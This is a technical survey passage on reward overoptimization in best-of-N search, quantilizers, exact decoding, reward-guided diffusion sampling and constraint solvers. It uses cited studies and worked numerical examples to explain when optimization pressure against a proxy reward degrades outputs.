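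Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train a language model on preference pairs without first fitting a reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 as the judge and found that the reinforcement learning formula described these methods' win rates well. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the divergence, though a quadratic in d, the square root of the divergence, fit about as well as the formula.

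Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the useful amount of optimization to the amount of preference data. In their model, true values are normal with standard deviation σ, the proxy comes from M comparisons, and K is the permitted divergence. The gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of known responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reason is that M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of n normal draws lies only about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. Data therefore runs into the same diminishing returns as candidates do. When data is the limit, doubling the gain means raising pM to roughly its fourth power. Ten times as much data justifies only 2.3 more nats, or about ten times as many candidates.

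Experiments to test this used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, up to 300,000 comparisons and N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, log M explained 99.0% and √M explained only 80.3%. These results rule out fast growth in M but barely distinguish √(log M) from log M. Tests on the larger proxies favoured √(log M).

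### Choosing how hard to search

If the average true reward peaks at some N, a designer would like to stop there. Khalaf and colleagues state that, for any bounded, non-negative true reward, this average either moves in one direction as N grows or turns exactly once. That is too general. Suppose the true reward is 0 for outputs in the bottom half of the proxy's ranking, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 up to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. The average is then 0.92 at N = 5, 0.06 at N = 500 and 0.99 at N = 50,000. Their claim does hold for best-of-N if the true reward rises once and then falls along the ranking. Unless designers know that it does, they can't infer from good or bad results at small N how a much larger N would do.

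Their method for finding the peak, HedgeTune, needs true scores for a sample of outputs, perhaps from a judge too slow or expensive to use every time. It solves for the setting at which more pressure stops raising the true reward. Soft best-of-N picks among the N candidates at random with weights exp(r/λ), where r is the proxy reward. It reaches this setting when a higher proxy rank no longer tends to come with a higher true reward among the selected outputs. They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of candidates at random. When rewards are uniformly distributed, its divergence from the base model differs by at most 0.007 nats from that of the tilted distribution with the same average reward.

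One experiment used 60,000 responses to a single prompt, with the proxy reversed on the top-scoring 5%. From about N = 50, tuned soft best-of-N achieved around 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. Other experiments used proxies trained on labels from a gold reward model, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Tuning recovered the peak in gold reward where one existed. Where the proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout, the best setting was to ignore the proxy and use the base model.

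Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-N falls short of an ideal policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

C/N + √(N × ε²).

Here ε² is the proxy's mean squared error on the base model's outputs, and C measures how rarely the base model produces what the ideal policy would. The C/N term shrinks with N because a larger set of candidates is more likely to include a good one. The other term grows because the search reaches rarer outputs, where the proxy may be badly wrong. The loss does grow this way in some constructed cases. The best N depends on each prompt's C and ε, which designers seldom know.

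The InferenceTimePessimism correction weights each candidate by how far its reward exceeds a threshold, and gives candidates below the threshold no weight. This approximates the best policy under a chi-squared penalty, which averages the squares of probability ratios and so penalizes making a rare output common much more heavily than KL does. The penalty's strength is set separately from N, the number of candidates. Once that strength is fixed, drawing more candidates cannot push performance below a guaranteed level.

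With 8,192 candidates from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, the correction's benefit depended on the reward model. On grade-school mathematics problems with the smallest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the correction raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N gained 13.1% and the correction 12.4%. Switching to a better reward model therefore changed accuracy more than switching methods did. Many of the differences across tasks were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured the correction, because Huang and colleagues picked its best penalty strength but did not tune N.

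Results that stop improving as N grows may also mean that random sampling is no longer finding better candidates. In *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) gave an 8-billion-parameter base model 520 harmful requests. Going from 32 candidates to 64 raised the average reward, but the share of harmful responses stayed near 9%. Their method instead adjusts a whole response at once by following the reward's gradient. It reached higher rewards than best-of-64 and also did better on the actual measures of safety, truthfulness and reasoning, so in those tests the reward could be optimized further than best-of-64 did without making the responses worse.

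### Temperature limits and quantilizers

A designer without true scores for tuning can still limit the search in advance, for example by sampling from the tilted distribution at a high temperature λ. If one output's reward exceeds another's by g, tilting raises its probability relative to the other by at most a factor of exp(g/λ).

Jessica Taylor proposed a different limit in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer ranks the base model's outputs by reward, takes the top fraction q by probability, and samples from that fraction in proportion to the base model. No output becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was under the base model. So if a harm can be measured as a non-negative number, its expected value is at most 1/q times the base model's, even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is. Best-of-N has the same guarantee with N in place of 1/q.

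The flawed reward from the earlier example shows what the methods cost. (For the chi-squared weights, the threshold is a reward of 0.)

| Method | Chance of a flawed output | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | −0.02 |
| Tilted distribution, λ = 3 | 7% | 0.18 |
| Tilted distribution, λ = 1 | 71% | −1.14 |
| Chi-squared weights | 13% | 0.82 |
| Best of 10 | 10% | 1.20 |
| Best of 100 | 63% | −0.35 |
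| Quantilizer, top 10% | 10% | 1.42 |
| Quantilizer, top 1% | 100% | −2.00 |

A temperature of 3 is close to the best choice here, but it still loses most of the possible gain. Exponential weights magnify the flaw's very high score, and the only way to limit this effect is to weaken the preference for good outputs as well. Best-of-N and quantilizers use only the ranking, so the size of the flawed score doesn't affect them. But they fail just as badly once N or 1/q is large enough for flawed outputs to dominate the selection.

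Sampling at low temperatures can also require many candidates. Huang and colleagues calculate that rejection sampling from the tilted distribution can take on the order of exp(R/λ) candidates, where R is the range of the reward, while chi-squared weights take on the order of R divided by the penalty strength. If R is 1 and both λ and the penalty strength are 0.1, that is about 22,000 candidates against about 10. *ETS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) spreads the sampling over several points in the text. At each point, the program draws possible continuations, completes each one several times to estimate its average exp(r/λ), and picks one by weight. Best-of-N is the special case with a single such point and λ near zero. The error bound for ETS also grows exponentially as λ falls, so lowering λ adds inference error unless the number of candidates increases.

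The quantilizer's main drawback is that it passes over good outputs. If the reward were perfect, sampling from the top 10% would give an average true value of 1.75, while best-of-1,000 would give 3.24. The guarantee is also limited by the base model, since a harm with a 1% chance under the base model may have a 10% chance under the quantilizer. The guarantee weakens quickly over a series of choices. A system that quantilizes ten successive actions at q = 0.1 may make a particular sequence up to 10^10 times as probable as it is under the base model.

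### Searching for the most probable text

A program can also use the language model's own probability as the objective, rather than an external reward, and search for the most likely text. Translation systems did this for years with beam search, which keeps a few of the most probable partial translations at each step.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) replaced beam search with an exact search for the most probable translation. Adding a token can only lower a text's probability, so their program could discard any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far. With a Transformer model on a standard English–German test set, the most probable translation was the empty string for more than half of the sentences. Beam search scored about 30 on BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, because it usually missed the most probable translation, while exact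 search scored about 2.

An empty text can be a translation model's most probable output. Suppose a model ends the translation at once with probability 0.001, and the best 20-word translation has an average probability of 0.6 per word. That translation has probability 0.6^20, or about 0.00004, so the empty string is 27 times as probable. Good translations are more probable in total, but that probability is spread over many wordings. A program that samples one text from the model returns the empty string once in a thousand tries. A program that draws 1,000 texts and keeps the most probable returns it about 63% of the time, and exact search always does.

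Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that a model's most likely text can be degenerate even if the model has learned its data perfectly. A tiny share of blank or repetitive examples in the training data is enough to make one of them the most likely text. On this account, the learned distribution may be fine, and the misspecification lies in searching for its most likely text. When they fixed the output length in advance, exact search gave more fluent and relevant texts. Degenerate texts were still the most likely outputs of several versions of the language model LLaMA-7B.

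Newer models write much longer answers, which makes exact search even less feasible. The nearest evidence comes from the power-sampling experiments of 2025 and 2026, which show that moderately favoring probable text can improve reasoning. The most probable answer could still be useless, just as best-of-10 improved outputs under the flawed reward while best-of-1,000 ruined them.

### The same pressure applied in training

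With the same reward, base model and temperature, reinforcement learning and sampling at inference time have the same target, a tilted distribution. If both reached it, a wrong reward would do equal damage. Any difference must come from how each method falls short of that distribution, or from people optimizing the reward more strongly with one method than with the other.

Gao and colleagues made the most direct comparison between best-of-N and reinforcement learning. At equal KL divergence, best-of-N both improved and overoptimized faster. But reinforcement learning also increases divergence through changes that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, so equal divergence does not mean equal optimization pressure, and the result does not show that search at inference time is more dangerous. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started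 with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward and then reached a somewhat higher gold peak, which is modest evidence in favour of training, from GPT-3 models and one family of reward models. Aouad and colleagues found the same scaling for best-of-N and for the tilted distribution, but they computed the latter by reweighting stored samples and did not train a policy.

Training can apply far more optimization pressure than best-of-N. Best-of-N would need about 1.3 billion candidates for every answer to reach a KL divergence of 20 nats from the original model. Best-of-100 can make an output at most 100 times more likely, which raises a one-in-a-billion output to at most one in ten million. Reinforcement learning has no such cap, because each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely and the next round samples from the updated model. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs without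 a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

Search and training probably also exploit different errors in the reward. Search starts afresh on each prompt, so it can exploit an error that occurs only on that prompt. A trained model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training should favour errors that recur across many prompts, such as excessive reward for long answers.

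On this evidence, inference-time search is not inherently worse than training against the same reward, at least when the search is best-of-N. Best-of-N's distance from the base model grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. Other kinds of search, including methods that follow a reward's gradient, reward-guided image generators (some of which use best-of-N internally) and planners that exploit errors in a learned world model, can move far from the base model without drawing billions of candidates.

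## Guided diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time, usually over a few dozen steps. Guidance changes the direction of each step so that the finished image matches a label or text prompt, or scores well on a reward function. In a single run, it can move the output far from what the base model usually produces. Researchers use the same methods to generate molecules and proteins and to plan robot movements.

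In practice, guidance samples from a different distribution than the tilted one it is usually said to sample from, and the results can look as if the reward were wrong even when it is correct.

### Denoising

Training starts by spoiling good images. For a time t between 0 and 1, a program mixes an image with random noise:

X_t = (1 − t) × noise + t × image.

X_t is pure noise at t = 0, the image X_1 at t = 1, and a mixture of the two in between. A network learns to predict X_1 from X_t at every t. Many images could have produced the same noisy picture x, so the network learns to predict their average, E[X_1 | X_t = x], which is blurry when t is close to 0.

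The prediction also supplies the score function, ∇log p_t(x), where p_t is the probability density of noisy pictures at time t:

E[X_1 | X_t = x] = x/t + ((1 − t)²/t) × ∇log p_t(x).

This is Tweedie's formula. The score is the direction in which a noisy picture's probability increases fastest, so its energy decreases fastest in that direction. Like searching for low energy, computing the score doesn't require Z.

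To generate an image, the program draws pure noise and follows the score in small steps. Some samplers are deterministic after the first draw, while others add fresh noise at every step. With an exact score and small enough steps, both kinds produce the same distribution, but guidance can make their distributions differ.

### Guidance toward a label or prompt

Let c be a label such as "dog". Bayes' rule splits the score for dog pictures into the base model's score and the gradient of a classifier, ∇log p_t(c | x). Classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021, multiplies the classifier's part by a guidance scale γ:

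guided score = ∇log p_t(x) + γ ∇log p_t(c | x).

Its target is p(x) p(c | x)^γ. This is a tilted distribution whose reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability.

The method needs a classifier that works on noisy pictures. Ho and Salimans removed this requirement with classifier-free guidance, which has become the standard way to make image generators follow a label or prompt. One network learns to denoise both with and without the label, and the difference between its two scores takes the classifier's place:

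guided score = ∇log p_t(x) + γ [∇log p_t(x | c) − ∇log p_t(x)].

The target, p(x | c)^γ p(x)^(1−γ), is the same as before up to a constant. At γ = 1 it is the ordinary distribution of dog pictures. Higher values favour pictures that the implied classifier labels "dog" with high probability. If that probability is 0.99 for a clear portrait of a dog and 0.6 for a picture of a half-hidden one, the classifier term favours the portrait by a factor of 1.65 at γ = 1. At γ = 7.5, a common default for the image generator Stable Diffusion, the factor is about 43, so some loss of variety is part of the objective as written.

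However, the sampler doesn't reach this target. At each noisy image, the exact correction depends on the average of p(c | X_1)^γ over the finished images that could follow. Both kinds of guidance instead take the average of p(c | X_1) and then raise it to the power γ. The two agree at γ = 1 but not in general. For example, if every finished image clearly is or isn't a dog, p(c | x) is always 1 or 0, and raising it to a positive power doesn't change it. The target is then the same at every positive γ, but the sampler still multiplies its correction by γ.

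*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Bradley and Nakkiran that a deterministic and a noisy sampler with the same guidance produce different distributions, neither of which is the tilted distribution. The mismatch also appears in masked discrete diffusion, where the model fills in hidden tokens instead of removing noise. In the small examples of *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025), the sampled distribution differed from the target at every positive guidance strength. In *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026), samples drawn with strong guidance clustered too tightly, and some fell where the original data has low probability. According to *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026), strong guidance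 often reduces variety and oversaturates colours in images.

Users still prefer guided images because images from plain conditional sampling often look worse. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) prove in *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* that classifier-free guidance lowers the average of 1/p(c | x). An image with a classifier probability of 0.01 adds 100 to the sum being averaged, and one with 0.9 adds about 1.1, so the guarantee mainly concerns images that barely show the class. The proof doesn't explain why guided images look better. Guidance may happen to offset errors in the learned score, in which case a more faithful sampler could produce worse images.

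### Guidance by a reward

Reward guidance replaces the classifier with any function r that scores finished images. The diffusion literature usually makes λ multiply the reward, so it is one divided by the temperature in the earlier formulas, and a larger λ means a stronger reward. With that convention the target is p(x) exp(λr(x)), and the exact correction needs

h_t(x) = E[exp(λr(X_1)) | X_t = x].

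For a noisy image x at time t, h_t(x) is the average of exp(λr) over all the ways the base model could finish the image. Its logarithm plays the same role as V did for partial texts. A deterministic sampler adds ½σ_t² ∇log h_t(x) to the base model's velocity, where σ_t is the noise schedule. A sampler that adds fresh noise at each step uses twice that correction. If the schedule makes the finished image independent of the starting noise (a "memoryless" schedule), the samples follow the tilted distribution exactly.

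Nobody can compute h_t for a real image model. The usual substitute draws k possible finished images from the current state and averages exp(λr) over them. Each draw takes extra computation at every guided step, so k is small, often 1. A method that needs even less computation scores the network's single prediction of the finished image. Early in sampling, that prediction may be a blurred average that resembles none of the images the model could produce.

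Averaging a few samples gives an unbiased estimate of h_t, but guidance uses the logarithm of h_t. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steepest Guidance* that this non-linear step biases the result. The estimated direction is a weighted average of the reward's gradients at the k finished images, with weights proportional to exp(λr). With one sample, the weight is always 1 whatever its reward, so the estimate is on average λ times the gradient of the expected reward.

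### One sample and a correct objective

*Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) showed that the few-sample estimate is enough to cause reward hacking in diffusion models, which researchers had blamed on complicated neural rewards or on biases from training. The proof uses a normal distribution as the base model and a reward that falls with the squared distance from a point a, so the reward hacking can't be due to a complicated reward.

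Take a base model with mean 0 and variance 1, the reward −(x − 2)², and λ = 1. The exact tilted distribution is normal with

mean = 2 × 2λ/(1 + 2λ) = 1.33 and variance = 1/(1 + 2λ) = 0.33.

For one-sample guidance with a deterministic sampler, their formulas give

mean = 2 × √(πλ) × e^(−λ) × erfi(√λ) = 2.15 and variance = e^(−2λ) = 0.14.

Here erfi is the imaginary error function, with erfi(1) ≈ 1.65. The average output is greater than 2, the point where the reward is highest. Under exact tilting, the average is 4λ/(1 + 2λ), which stays below 2 for every λ.

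The guidance is too strong because it does not account for the remaining uncertainty about the finished output. If v is the variance of the finished output given the current state, the exact push equals the one-sample push divided by 1 + 2λv. In the example, v falls from 1 at the start to 0.5 halfway and 0 at the end, so at any given state the one-sample push is three times as strong as the exact push at the start, twice as strong halfway, and correct only at the end.

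The deterministic sampler overshoots 2 for a related reason. Halfway through sampling, the average state and the average predicted endpoint are both 1.45. Because this prediction is below 2, guidance keeps pushing upward. But the prediction averages over the endpoints that noisy sampling could reach, whereas the deterministic sampler would bring the average to 2.05 with no further guidance. Guidance later pushes back down, but too weakly to correct the overshoot. When the sampler adds fresh noise at every step, the same one-sample guidance leaves the average below 2.

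| | Mean | Variance | Average reward | KL from base | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 1 | −5.00 | 0 | −5.00 |
| Exact tilted distribution | 1.33 | 0.33 | −0.78 | 1.10 | −1.88 |
| One sample, deterministic | 2.15 | 0.14 | −0.16 | 2.88 | −3.04 |
| One sample, fresh noise | 1.73 | 0.25 | −0.32 | 1.82 | −2.14 |

One-sample guidance gets a higher reward than the exact distribution. This is a failure because the base model accounts for everything the reward leaves out, such as whether a picture looks real, and the designer chose λ to balance the two. The last column shows the objective that the tilted distribution maximizes, and both approximations score lower on it than the exact distribution does. The base model and the reward are correct, so the error comes entirely from inference.

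Taking more samples improves the result slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the distance between the k-sample result and the one-sample result is at most of order √(log k), so going from 10 samples to 10,000 only doubles the bound. The bound's constant is unspecified, so it can't be used to calculate how many samples the example needs. Other work shows, however, that the estimate converges to exact guidance as k approaches infinity.

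Other approximations can cause the opposite error. Memoryless schedules are numerically unstable near the start, so practitioners use different ones. With these schedules, guidance moves the mean too little and leaves the variance too large, even when h_t is known exactly. This partly offsets the few-sample error.

Takakura and colleagues avoid the logarithm and follow the gradient of the expected reward, which a few samples can estimate without bias. But following a different direction leads to a different distribution, even when the estimate is unbiased. In the example, the basic version of their method gives the results in the fresh-noise row of the table. Their regularized version provably converges to its optimum under certain assumptions.

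### Choosing between distant modes

Image distributions have many separate clusters, or modes. A prompt for a diner might produce signs with the right word in one cluster and gibberish in another. Exact guidance can steer an early noisy picture toward a distant cluster, because h_t averages over every possible ending and the exponential gives great weight to the best ones. Practical guidance draws only a few endings, usually from the cluster where the picture is already heading, so a distant cluster hardly affects the direction, however high its reward.

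Dandapanthula and Boffi make this precise with two equally likely, well-separated clusters, one on each side of zero. The reward is 0 on the right and −R on the left. The probability of ending on the right is:

- 1/(1 + e^(−λR)) under the exact tilted distribution;
- 1/2 under guidance with any finite number of samples;
- 1 − 2^(−n) under best-of-n applied to guided samples.

Guidance fails here because the reward is flat on each side, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Best-of-n works because only one of its n runs has to end on the right. In simulation, guided samples ended on the right 50.2% of the time, and best-of-4 raised this to 93.1%, close to the predicted 93.75%.

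A flat reward is the worst case for a method that follows gradients. With a smooth reward, guidance tilted the samples toward the better cluster. Best-of-n does not recover the tilted distribution in general, because it ignores the size of R. If λR = 1, the tilted distribution gives the better cluster a probability of 0.73, so best-of-4 is too selective. If λR = 5, that probability is 0.993, and matching it takes about seven runs.

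Guidance can look too weak when it moves too few samples between clusters. In another experiment, the base model spread its samples evenly over 18 squares of a checkerboard, and the reward favoured points near the centre. Exact tilting gave a total variance of 0.46, against 1.93 for one-sample guidance and 1.40 for eight-sample guidance, because guidance left too many samples in distant squares. The same sampler can therefore collapse samples within a cluster while barely moving them between clusters, and a single guidance strength can't correct both.

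Selection also works on unfinished images. In *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling*, Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) run several denoising processes in parallel, generate a rough preview of each final image, and replace the less promising processes with copies of the more promising ones. They tested this with Stable Diffusion 1.4 on GenEval, which checks whether images contain the requested objects, using evaluators separate from the steering reward. The base model scored 45.3. Best-of-4 raised this to 53.9 and their method, with four processes, to 56.3. Two gradient-guidance methods scored below the base model, at 40.4 and 38.2, but they used a different reward and a single process each, so these results don't isolate the effect of using gradients instead of selection.

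### Reward damping

If the one-sample push is too strong by a known factor, a designer can divide by it. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward damping. For a normal base model with variance σ² in every direction, the damped strength is

λ_t = λ/(1 + 2λv_t), with v_t = σ²(1 − t)²/((1 − t)² + t²σ²).

In the worked example, λ_t rises from 1/3 at the start to 1/2 halfway and 1 at the end, which restores the exact mean and variance without extra computation. A constant reduction can't restore both. Setting λ to about 0.44 gives the right mean of 1.33 but a variance of 0.41 instead of 0.33.

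Real image distributions aren't normal and their variance is unknown, so in practice σ becomes a setting to tune. Dandapanthula and Boffi tested damping on FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. One reward measured how bright the top right of the image was relative to the rest. Undamped guidance raised this reward by removing the welder described in the prompt, while damped guidance kept the welder and still scored highly. When the reward was blueness, undamped guidance washed out a fox's orange fur, while damped guidance kept the fur orange and turned the sweater and background blue. With ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences, the undamped image of an archaeologist meant to be brushing talismans had no brush, and damping restored it.

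These comparisons use four images per condition, and the researchers adjusted σ between prompts. Still, the comparisons show that changing only the guidance schedule, not the reward, improves some images that look like reward hacking.

In a further experiment, the reward came from a vision-language model's answer to whether the image clearly showed a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE". The table gives the average probability of a "yes" over 20 images per method.

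| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| One-sample guidance | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Eight-sample guidance | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Damped guidance | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Undamped guidance lowered the reward it was meant to raise, since the score in the table comes from the same question that guided the sampler. Dandapanthula and Boffi describe the resulting images as reward hacking, but this is a failure to optimize. Damping beat no guidance by less than the margin of error, and with best-of-16 all four methods scored about the same, so most of the gain came from trying more starting noises.

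### When the reward itself is wrong

A better sampler can't correct a wrong reward, though it may keep outputs where the reward is still reliable. In *Stein Diffusion Guidance*, Nguyen, Blondé and Kalousis (2026) generated small molecules to bind to particular proteins. The true reward came from a docking simulation, which has no gradient, so they used a learned reward model instead. They deliberately steered the sampler toward rare molecules, where the reward model had few training examples. The model greatly overestimated the true rewards there, a problem they call reward overestimation. The resulting molecules were novel, but many were unlike drugs and hard to make.

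The correction adjusts the predicted finished molecules before they are scored. It moves a group of predictions toward molecules that are likely under the base model, given the current noisy state, and pushes the predictions apart so they don't all become the same. To count as a "hit", a molecule had to be novel, drug-like and easy enough to synthesize, and it had to dock well.

| Target protein | Unguided model | Guided, uncorrected | Guided, corrected |
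|---|---|---|---|
| Fa7 | 0.37% | 0.30% | 1.16% |
| 5ht1b | 4.67% | 0.03% | 22.69% |
| Jak2 | 1.17% | 0.00% | 9.17% |
| Parp1 | 1.93% | 0.67% | 8.78% |

Uncorrected guidance did worse than no guidance on all four proteins. The reward model was wrong about unfamiliar molecules, a learning error, and the crude prediction of the finished molecule steered the sampler toward them, an inference error. Correcting the inference error reduced the damage from the learning error without retraining the reward model. The benefit was smaller in ordinary image tasks, where the goal is not to find rare outputs. Accuracy in producing a requested label rose from 48.2% to 54.0%, but a standard measure of image realism got worse.

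A reward can be misspecified even if it isn't learned. In *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search*, Ramesh and Mardani (2025) search over the new noise added at each step. Their method tries several noise vectors, scores the predicted finished image for each, keeps the best and looks for improvements nearby. On small images, it raised average brightness from 0.50 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, while best-of-4 reached 0.58. With large search steps, it sometimes returned plain white images when the reward was for brightness and single-colour images when the reward was for small file size. A white image has the highest possible brightness, so the reward measured brightness correctly but didn't account for the prompt.

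Exact tilting would have given some protection here. At λ = 10, raising an image's brightness from 0.5 to 1 multiplies its relative probability by e^5, or about 150, which is far too little to make blank pictures common if the base model almost never produces them. The noise search has no such limit, because it can choose noise vectors that the sampler would practically never draw. Ramesh and Mardani's own white images are a counterexample to their claim that such searches avoid mode collapse because they only choose noise and use no gradients.

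Searches that do follow a reward model's gradient tend to add fine-grained noise to the image rather than change what it shows, according to *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026). The resulting image can score extremely well while containing patterns that mean nothing to a person.

### Fine-tuning for the same reward

Developers can instead train the diffusion model to produce high-reward images directly. This is amortized optimization, and with a KL penalty its target is again the tilted distribution. The fine-tuned model doesn't need to estimate h_t for each image, so it avoids the few-sample error, but training may introduce other errors and doesn't correct an error in the reward.

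*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that models trained on human-preference rewards repeated the same styles, colours and templates. Models trained on rewards that a program can verify often had worse faults, including missing backgrounds and repeated structures. A KL penalty mainly delayed these faults. Runs with and without the penalty had similar faults when they reached similar rewards. Training on several rewards at once also only delayed them, and early stopping was still necessary.

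In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), a model late in training added people to pictures whose prompts hadn't asked for any, and drifted toward an animated style. This fits the expectation that training favours exploiting errors that raise the reward across many prompts. But inference-time search can also find exploits that generalize. Ramesh and Mardani saw the same few across prompts, such as blurring the content, shrinking the subject and switching to a cartoon style, even though each search started afresh.

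Correcting the reward changes the next guided image, but a fine-tuned model, like a language model trained on a faulty reward, needs retraining.

### Reading a guidance scale

A guidance scale of 7.5 is less informative than it looks, partly because papers define the zero point differently. With γ as defined above, 1 means plain conditional sampling and 0 means ignoring the label. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) uses a scale s for the same method, where 0 means plain conditional sampling and −1 means ignoring the label.

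For reward guidance, the λ setting may not be the λ of the tilted distribution. In the FLUX.1 experiments, most runs used a λ of 50 or 100, but the program first rescaled the guidance direction to length 1, a common step for numerical stability. With one sample, multiplying the reward by ten then has no effect, whereas in the tilted distribution it would be the same as multiplying λ by ten.

At a given λ, exact tilting limits how much the relative probability of two outputs can change, but practical guidance doesn't, so λ can't be relied on as a safety limit when using it. In the worked example, the rewards at 2 and 1 differ by 1, so exact tilting with λ = 1 multiplies the probability of values near 2 relative to values near 1 by about 2.7. One-sample guidance with the deterministic sampler multiplies it by more than 500.

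The right strength also differs between prompts. A prompt for a blue bird needs little steering if the base model already draws one well, while a prompt for an unusual combination of objects may need a lot. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore set a target for the average reward and estimate, for each prompt, the smallest strength that reaches it.

More direct evidence comes from measuring outputs. In *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models*, Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad (2025) guided Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a model that rates how attractive a picture is, and measured how far the images moved from the base model's. With the base model set to 1, an earlier gradient method reached a reward of 1.26 at a distance of 3.67, while their own method, which combines gradients with selection, reached 1.61 at a distance of 3.12. They argue that this wasn't reward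 hacking, because the pictures still matched their prompts and looked good. The prompt check is useful evidence because it used a separate score, but it would miss faults that neither score measures, such as every picture having the same style.

For a fixed model, prompt, reward and sampler, a higher scale should strengthen the guidance but may not raise the reward, as the neon sign example showed. To find out whether the sampler or the reward caused a strange picture, a user can keep the reward fixed, improve the sampler by using more samples per step or damping, and compare pictures that score equally well. If the welder reappears, the sampler caused the problem, but if the best-scoring pictures are still blank and white, the reward needs another term.

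## Constraint solvers and learned energies

When a guided image comes out wrong, the sampler or the reward may be at fault. Bad answers from a constraint solver are easier to diagnose, because any solution it returns satisfies every constraint in its input. An unwanted solution therefore usually means that someone wrote the wrong constraints. Other systems learn constraints from examples as an energy function, then search for a low-energy answer. They can work on problems whose rules nobody has written down, but a low energy is weaker evidence of a correct answer than a solver's output is.

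### Three jobs and two workers

A manager has three jobs to divide between workers A and B. Each job costs 2 if A does it and 3 if B does. Let xᵢ be 1 if A gets job i and 0 if B gets it. The total cost is 9 − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃). Integer programming means finding whole numbers that minimize a cost like this, subject to linear constraints. If the only constraint is that each xᵢ is 0 or 1, a solver gives all three jobs to A, at a cost of 6.

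The manager wanted nobody to have more than two jobs but never wrote that down. Adding x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 2 for A and x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1 for B changes the answer to two jobs for A and one for B. Mistakes in writing the limit have different effects:

| Limit as written | Solver's answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | A gets all three | 6 |
| Two jobs each (as intended) | A gets two, B gets one | 7 |
| One job for A, two for B | A gets one, B gets two | 8 |
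| One job each | No solution | – |

Only the last mistake is easy to notice. The roster that costs 8 stays within the manager's real limit and just wastes money, so the mistake could go unnoticed for years.

A designer can also write the limit as an energy term, which Dai and Du set to 0 for permitted outputs and C for all others. C has to be large compared with the other terms. Overloading A saves 1, so with C = 0.5 the solver would still give A all three jobs, for a total of 6.5 against 7 for the best permitted assignment.

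A model trained on past rosters may follow the limit even if it isn't given the limit explicitly. Suppose A always got two jobs and B got one, with the three possible arrangements equally common. An autoregressive model that learned this distribution perfectly would give A the first job with probability 2/3 and would never give A a third job. But the same rosters fit the rule "A gets two jobs", which would be wrong if B became the cheaper worker.

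The model can also break the learned limit, because training may leave some probability of doing so. If the model still has a 2% chance of giving A a third job after the first two, it overloads A in about one roster in 150. A program that drew 100 rosters and kept the cheapest would return an overloaded one 49% of the time.

### What a solver guarantees

Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. The formula is usually a list of clauses, and every clause must have at least one true part. The limit on A becomes the clause "not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃", and the limit on B becomes "x₁ or x₂ or x₃". A solver might try setting x₁ and x₂ to true, which forces x₃ to be false under the first clause. When forced values contradict each other, the solver goes back and tries other values. Modern solvers also add a new clause that rules out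 the combination of values that caused the contradiction.

If a solver rules out every possibility, it has proved that no solution exists. A roster costing 6 would need x₁, x₂ and x₃ all to be true, which contradicts the first clause, so 7 is the lowest cost within the limit.

Integer programming solvers usually use bounds to prove that a solution is optimal. Suppose each job takes two hours and A can work for five. If we relax the problem so that A can take fractions of a job, A does two and a half, at a total cost of 6.5. No real roster can cost less than that, and real rosters cost whole numbers, so a roster costing 7 must be optimal. For larger problems, the solver fixes one variable at a time, computes a bound for each branch, and discards branches that can't improve on the best answer so far.

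Both problems are NP-hard, and every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. But an integer programming solver that stops early can still report its best answer along with a lower bound on the optimal cost. If the answer has a cost of 7 and the bound is 6.5, a manager knows that the answer is within 0.5 of optimal. Samplers for language models and images rarely provide such a limit on their inference error.

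In proof checking, the candidate output is a proof, and the constraint is that every step follows from the rules of logic. Any person or program can search for the proof, even an unreliable language model, because a separate program checks the result. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes the system as a programming language and proof assistant with a small trusted kernel and proofs that other programs can check independently.

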